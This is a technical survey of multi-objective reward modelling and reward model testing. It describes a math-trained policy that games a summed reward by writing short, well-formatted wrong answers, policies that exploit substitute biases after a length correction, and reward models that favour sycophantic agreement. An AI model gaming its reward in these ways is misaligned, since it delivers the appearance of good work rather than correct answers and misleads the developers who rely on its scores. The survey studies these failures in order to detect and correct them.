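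A developer can average attribute scores with a score for overall preference. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when two separate models supplied these scores, the average did worse in a best-of-*n* test than the overall score alone, because the attribute model had less data and was weaker. Training one shared model to produce both kinds of score fixed the problem. That model's overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the attribute labels had apparently improved it without any combining rule. These tests used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

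### When total reward rises and accuracy falls

A fixed sum can damage the attribute that matters most even if every score in it is valid. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 math problems using GRPO and gave equal weight to three rewards:

- **Accuracy:** 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0.
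- **Format:** 1 if the response contains a reasoning block followed by an answer block and nothing else, otherwise 0.
- **Length:** 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, falling steadily to 0 at the 3,000-token limit.

Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted responses with the wrong answer. The researchers call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*.

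A correct response in the right format earns 3 points, but the policy converged on responses that earn 2 because long reasoning risks exceeding the length limit. Suppose that a careful attempt is right 50% of the time and finishes within the limit 60% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 for correctness, 0.6 for format and 0.6 for length, or 1.7 in total. A quick guess that always finishes but is right only 10% of the time has an expected reward of 2.1. Finishing within the limit in effect counts twice, because a response that exceeds it usually loses both the format and the length reward.

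Once guessing is common, the policy has trouble recovering, because a group of responses that are all wrong provides no training signal for accuracy. This experiment used eight responses per problem. If every problem were equally hard, the share of all-wrong groups would rise from 9% to 47% as accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

Yuan and colleagues propose updating the weights during training. For each of the *K* rewards, their method, AMRP, tracks a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the mean of the averages, the weight is

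$$w_i=\frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j},\qquad U_i=\ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big).$$

The first factor of $U_i$ is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second when it is unstable, and the third when it has stopped improving or is getting worse. Suppose the averages are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for both format and length, and none is changing. The weights are then about 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. A wrong response with full marks for format and length now gets 0.13 points instead of 2.

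The table shows average results on three sets of competition problems, including results for a fixed sum that gives accuracy twice the weight of each other reward.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy doubled | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

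The adaptive weights gave the best accuracy but did considerably worse on format and length, and their plain average was worse than that of either fixed sum. Most people would accept that trade-off for a math model, but this is a judgment about priorities. The plain average reflects a different judgment, since it is itself a weighted sum with equal weights.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The main results come from single runs, and the hardest test has only 30 different problems. The researchers tried 12 settings and reported the one that did best on the same problems they used for the final comparison. All 12 beat fixed equal weights, but two ended below the untrained model's accuracy.

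Equal weights don't always cause this failure. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, they raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, while adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. The training algorithm also matters. When Qwen3-4B was trained with PPO instead of GRPO, equal weights gave 54.3% accuracy, only slightly below the starting point.

The effect also appeared in a task where a Llama model had to answer questions and cite sources. With equal weights, it scored 81.0 for citations but only 37.4 for correctness. In a similar case, a response cited the document that named the right person, Rob Davies, but never gave his name. Adaptive weights raised correctness to 65.7 and citations to 85.4. But the adaptive weights made little difference when the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, raising the Qwen model's average from 78.9 to 79.5. Those scores tend to rise together, so there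 was little imbalance to correct.

A simpler remedy for the math problems would be to give the format and length rewards only to correct answers, much as Posterior-GRPO does with code that passes its tests. The study didn't try this.

### Who sets the weights in four recent methods

Researchers have proposed several other ways to stop one attribute from dominating. They differ in what determines the weights:

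| Method | What sets the weights | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO (2026) | The developer | The developer's own priorities, once every reward is on the same scale |
| ENCORE | A formula based on how each score is distributed | Scores with evenly spread ratings predicted people's choices less well |
| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | A model trained on comparisons, with automatic corrections | Past preferences on similar prompts, and a balance between dimensions during training |
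| STAGE | A formula based on each answer's own scores | The weakest attributes need the most attention |

GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer and then standardizes the totals within the group, while **GDPO** standardizes each reward within the group before adding them. Suppose that one of eight answers is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three fail on both. GRPO gives the first five the same total. GDPO gives the correct answer 2.65 for accuracy and −1 for format, for a total of 1.65, and gives each wrong but well-formatted answer −0.38 and 1, for a total of 0.62. In Yuan and colleagues' math experiment, GDPO with equal weights reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 37.5% for GRPO, and adaptive weights raised it to 57.2%. But the correct answer in the example scored higher because correct answers were rarer than well-formatted ones. Meeting a trivial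 formatting rule would have counted just as much if only one answer in eight had done so.

ENCORE sets the weights before training begins. Li and colleagues selected ten safety rules with GPT-4's help, had a Llama 3 model rate answers under each rule, and calculated the entropy $H_k$ of the ratings for each rule *k*. Entropy is zero if every rating is the same and highest if all ratings are equally common. Each rule's weight is proportional to $e^{-H_k/2}$. The researchers chose this formula to give less weight to rules with higher entropy, which were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with a correlation as strong as −0.96.

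ENCORE scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety tasks, 3 points more than equal weighting did. Most of the gain came from one of the five task sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

This approach may not suit other attributes. Ratings can vary widely because a rule is unreliable or because the answers really differ. In HelpSteer2, a formula that penalizes entropy would probably give coherence more weight than correctness, although coherence correlates much less closely with helpfulness (0.50). Li and colleagues' proof that high-entropy rules deserve little weight assumes that such rules don't rate the better answer higher.

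*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that compares answers along three dimensions, which it learns from existing comparisons instead of starting from named attributes. The learned dimensions correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The method compares each answer with the other seven on every dimension, standardizes the results within each dimension, and adds them with weights that the preference model produces for that prompt.

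A controller tracks each dimension's share of the total variance in the scores for signs that the policy is exploiting one dimension. It intervenes if the shares move too far from where they started. Suppose the shares begin at one-third each and shift to 60%, 20% and 20%. At full strength, the controller multiplies the first weight by 0.43 and the other two by 1.29. It also strengthens the KL penalty until the shares return to balance.

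This method won 56.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons after a correction for length, while GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 41.9%. Both started from the same Llama 3 model, and their reward models learned from the same data. With only one dimension, the method won 44.2%, so most of its advantage came from keeping the dimensions separate. The controller added 3.7 points after three passes through the training prompts and 8.7 after five. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and the researchers tested only one starting policy.

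Umer and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover a quality that the preference model doesn't represent. A developer also can't easily set a minimum for truthfulness, because no dimension measures truthfulness alone.

**STAGE** (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls when each attribute enters training as well as how much it counts. A language model scored answers on 15 attributes. A short trial run ranked the attributes by difficulty, based on how slowly and erratically their scores improved. Creativity was in the hardest group, along with reasoning quality and numerical sensitivity, and helpfulness was in the easiest. Training starts with the hardest attribute and adds the next one each time the current scores stabilize or 100 steps have passed, keeping the earlier ones in the reward.

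Within each answer, an attribute with score $s_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{1-s_i}$, so the lowest score gets the most weight. This rule is a soft version of the minimum. For answer A, the weights are 0.33 for helpfulness and 0.67 for truthfulness, which gives a reward of 0.43. C also gets 0.43, and B ranks first with 0.50.

A small Qwen model trained with STAGE averaged 44.8 over 16 test scores, compared with 39.3 for the best alternative, which trained on all 15 attributes from the start. But the entire lead comes from two scores on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. On the other 14, STAGE averaged 40.3 and the alternative 40.7. With a larger Llama model, STAGE led by about 1 point on those 14. The soft minimum without the staged schedule averaged 38.1, slightly less than the alternative.

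All of these are single runs with automatic judges, and none of the 16 scores measures creativity. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether introducing creativity early made the policy more creative.

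## Testing which attributes the finished reward model rewards

A finished reward model returns a number without a reason. Its developer knows which attributes the annotators' instructions named, but a policy will learn whatever the scores actually favor. Many developers also download a reward model that someone else trained. They can test it in four ways:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
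|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy on new answers, one attribute at a time | Whether true answers, working code or better stories get higher scores | Why they get higher scores |
| Change one feature of an answer | How many points the feature is worth | Features that nobody thought of changing |
| Analyze the preference labels | Which features people chose, including unexpected ones | Whether the chosen answers were correct |
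| Optimize against the model | What a policy will exploit | Problems that appear with another policy or with more training |

### Accuracy for each attribute

Scores on the original RewardBench are now close to the maximum, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), so the benchmark no longer separates good reward models well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished requests from real chatbot users. In every part except Ties, the reward model scores four answers, exactly one of which is right, so guessing would score 25%.

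| Part | Prompts | How the researchers decided which answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each answer and had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then people checked |
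| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers |

For the factuality part, the researchers collected ordinary answers and also told models to slip in subtle errors. Two judges assessed the answers, and the researchers checked only a sample of the verdicts by hand, so a reward model that shares a misconception with both judges gets credit for it. The test omits answers on which the judges disagreed, which are probably the hardest ones.

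The table gives some of the published scores. The first and last rows are ordinary reward models, and the others are language models acting as judges.

| Model | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 81.1 |
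| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 83.7 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 86.2 |

Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM have the same average, but their factuality scores differ by 8.6 points, too large a gap to be chance with 475 prompts. A developer who cares about truthfulness should compare factuality scores and ignore the average. The Skywork model still led the benchmark when *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 date from 2025, and their successors would probably score higher.

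RewardBench 2 has no part for code or creative writing. For code, a developer can use RM-Bench, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes in detail. RM-Bench has 228 coding prompts with answers that unit tests have sorted into right and wrong, and 129 chat prompts where the wrong answer is a copy of the right one with factual errors added. For stories, LitBench tests agreement with Reddit's voters. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 is relevant to creativity because it tests whether a reward model scores equally good answers about equally. For example, when a question asks for a color of the rainbow, every right color should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that fails this test will narrow a policy's range of answers for no good reason, as in the earlier example of the river metaphor.

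These scores predict how well a reward model performs in some uses much better than in others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices, and factuality had the strongest correlation of the benchmark's six parts.

The benchmark was much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. Some higher-scoring ones did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a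 top reward model, starting from their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies they trained. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will train a good policy, although a low score is still a good reason to reject one.

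### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model can pick the right answers in a test by rewarding an attribute other than the one the test is meant to measure. For example, if the true answers also tend to be longer, a model that just counts words will pass.

Length was the first shortcut of this kind to get wide attention. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that much of the reward policies gained in training came from writing longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting policy. People's votes have a similar bias. In 2024 Chatbot Arena began offering style-adjusted rankings, which add length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots. The adjusted score estimates how a chatbot would do against rivals whose answers have the same length and format. Some reward models also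 correct for length, as ArmoRM does with its verbosity score.

A developer can test a feature directly by changing only that feature in an answer and comparing the two scores. Some features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. Changing a feature like jargon requires a language model to rewrite the answer, which may change other things too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) deals with this by rewriting twice, once to add the feature and once to produce a version without it, so that both versions are rewrites. It also asks people to compare 100 pairs for each feature. If people's preference for the feature matches the reward model's, the feature's effect on the score may be legitimate.

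Fein and colleagues ran tests like these on four recent reward models and one from 2023. To test the effect of length, they used school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). The 2023 model picked the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several recent models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their training data had been filtered to remove the preference for length, which apparently overcorrected it.

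The developer should measure the effect of length among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers that compete in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published length correction on five reward models. After the correction, the four most advanced models favored shorter answers within each prompt, and in three of them the within-prompt correlation with length was stronger than before. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which hid this bias.

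Recent reward models also penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A small penalty for hedging a correct answer would be reasonable, since a direct one is more useful. But all five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, even though the hedged version misleads less.

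The table shows two further tests. In the first, the user suggests an answer, and the figures cover only questions that the reward model gets right without the suggestion. In the second, the researchers attached a low, medium or high confidence statement to correct answers and measured whether the model favored higher confidence on the questions it could answer, with a correlation of 1 being ideal.

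| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.18 |

The Skywork Llama model, which led RewardBench 2, switches away from a correct answer about 30% of the time when the user suggests a wrong one. Ordinary accuracy tests can't reveal this because their prompts rarely include a user's mistaken guess.

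The most informative edit for testing truthfulness is to introduce a single false fact, such as the wrong year in the earlier answers about the Suez Canal. The developer should also vary how confident the same answer sounds, because annotators can miss errors due to tone. If hedging lowers the score more than a false date does, the reward model will rank a confident answer with the wrong date above a hedged answer with the right one.

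### Finding the attributes in the labels

Single-feature tests depend on someone suspecting the feature. A developer who has the preference labels can search them for features that nobody suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in four steps:

1. Convert both answers in each pair to embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here describes each difference using about 4 of 32 learned features.
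3. Have a language model read pairs with high values for a feature and describe it in words.
4. Use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning against an answer of the same length.

These are some of the results for widely used datasets:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
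| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |

The last row shows why a developer should read examples before drawing conclusions. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. That is a more likely explanation than hostility to environmentalism, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe their politics as center or left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who asked about it.

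The researchers used refusals in LMArena to test whether a feature in the labels affects the reward model. A model trained on the original labels chose the right answer on 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety prompts, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and trained again, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the benchmark's other parts didn't clearly change.

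This method can't measure truthfulness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The method can show that people chose confident answers, but not whether those answers were true. The features also accounted for only 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance on the same labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead prompts a language model to find principles. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, 28 of its 50 principles significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from their own method.

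Labels can favor an attribute that the instructions discourage, even when a language model does the labeling. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to labels that a Gemma model produced with Claude's constitution as its instructions. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

What a reward model learns may also differ from its labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated each feature's effect on the score. Training raised the reward for harmlessness, which was intended, and lowered the reward for eloquence, which was not an intended target. With other features equal, harmless answers scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before training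 and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

Even so, the trained model ranked 26% of the pairs in its own training data against the human label, including 8% where it had previously agreed with the label. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but many of the labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Where it did favor one answer, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had always agreed with the label, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had always disagreed. A developer who finds such disagreements should have people reread a sample before assuming the reward model is wrong.

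The researchers also had a language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different style without changing their meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell by 3 points, to 71%. The only feature with a significant effect was how positive the text sounded.

### Optimizing against the model

A developer can use best-of-*n* sampling to test, with little compute, how reliable a reward model remains under optimization. The developer increases *n* and evaluates the chosen answers with methods independent of the reward model, such as hidden tests for code, fact checks against sources for truthfulness, and readers for stories.

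In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study with the "gold" reward model described earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the gain in the gold score under best-of-*n* sampling follows a simple curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing from 16 answers gains 0.90 points, and the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers. With 100,000 answers it falls to 0.61, although the reward model's score keeps rising. Most of the gain comes well before the peak, so a developer loses little by stopping early.

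Lamparth and colleagues have since studied the effect of correcting one bias before training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the Skywork Llama model to compute the reward and subtracting a penalty for length. The table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
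| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and that test would have called the correction a success. The same training without the length penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, which takes extra words. They call the result *reward bias substitution*, because the policy exploits a different bias once the developer suppresses the first. The experiment covered one small policy and one reward model, though each setting had four runs.

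They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the starting policy. The correction succeeds with one starting policy and lowers true quality with another, but every benchmark score is the same in both cases. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend optimizing from at least two different starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. *BiasReducer* (2026) offers a prompt for a language-model judge that could help track these attributes. It flags flattery, overconfidence and padding, but only when the user's request doesn't justify them.

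Rewards built from fact checks need the same test. Amatya and colleagues used each reward they studied to score answers from several trained policies. FAITH's reward rated FLAME's answers above those of the model without factuality training, but none of the benchmarks did. The three-part reward designed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, because its factuality term outweighed the term meant to keep answers relevant.

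### An example: a good average that hides a failure

Suppose a company needs a reward model for a general assistant. Before testing, it requires 80% accuracy overall and 75% for each attribute. It also requires that a false claim lower the score more than a hedge does, and that optimization not increase the share of answers with false claims.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 pairs | 84.4% | Pass |
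| Helpfulness (400 pairs) | 93% | Pass |
| Following instructions (200 pairs) | 90% | Pass |
| Working code (200 pairs) | 88% | Pass |
| Truthfulness (200 pairs) | 58% | Fail |
| Score change from one false date, and from one hedge | −0.4 and −0.9 | Fail |
| Answers with a false claim, one sample → best of 64 | 18% → 27% | Fail |

The average depends on the mix of pairs. With only 50 truthfulness pairs instead of 200, the same model would have averaged 89%.

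To find the cause, the company divides the truthfulness pairs by tone. The reward model picks the true answer in 86 of the 100 pairs where the true answer sounds at least as confident as the false one, but in only 30 of the 100 where the false answer sounds more confident. The score changes explain the difference, since a true answer with a hedge scores 0.5 points below a confident answer with a false date and would win only 38% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. In the best-of-64 test, choosing the highest-scoring answers makes falsehoods more common, which confirms that the problem matters in practice.

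The company could collect more comparisons in which the confident answer is false and give the annotators sources. It could also require answers to pass a separate fact check. Subtracting points for confidence would be risky, since the policy might exploit another bias instead. The company should repeat all the tests after any change.

### Looking inside the reward model

The tests so far treat the reward model as a black box. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, introduces software for examining its internals, and tries it on an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM. A typical reward model computes its score from a final list of numbers *h*, which is the sum of contributions $c_k$ from its components:

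$$r=w^\top h+b=\sum_k w^\top c_k+b.$$

The weights *w* and the constant *b* are fixed after training, so the software can calculate exactly how many points each component adds. In both models, most of these points came from the last few layers.

However, the score may not depend much on a component that adds many points to it. Nadaf checked this by *patching*, which replaces a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measures the change in score. On one helpfulness pair, the Skywork model's last layer contributed the most points, but patching the first layer changed the score the most. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, so their exact values mean little. A developer who edited the components with the largest contributions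 could easily miss the ones that most affect the score.

The study's results for particular attributes are even less certain. For each of six concepts, Nadaf looked for a direction in Skywork's internal activity that represents it, then pushed the activity along that direction. Pushing toward confidence raised the score, but so did pushing toward hedging, which should be nearly its opposite. Pushing toward agreement raised the score most, although the same model heavily penalized sycophantic answers when Nadaf compared pairs of texts. Perhaps all six directions partly represent general answer quality. The text comparisons used only one to three pairs per bias, and Nadaf says rigorous conclusions would need far more pairs.

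Internal methods have been more useful for correcting biases that other tests have already found. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for hedging. Removing that direction from the activity before the model computed its score reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. A similar correction for length improved best-of-64 results on AlpacaEval for four of the five, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

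The strength of the correction has to suit the model. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the confidence correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The method did not fix sycophancy. Whenever Fein and colleagues made a model agree less with users who were wrong, it also agreed less with users who were right or got worse in some other way.
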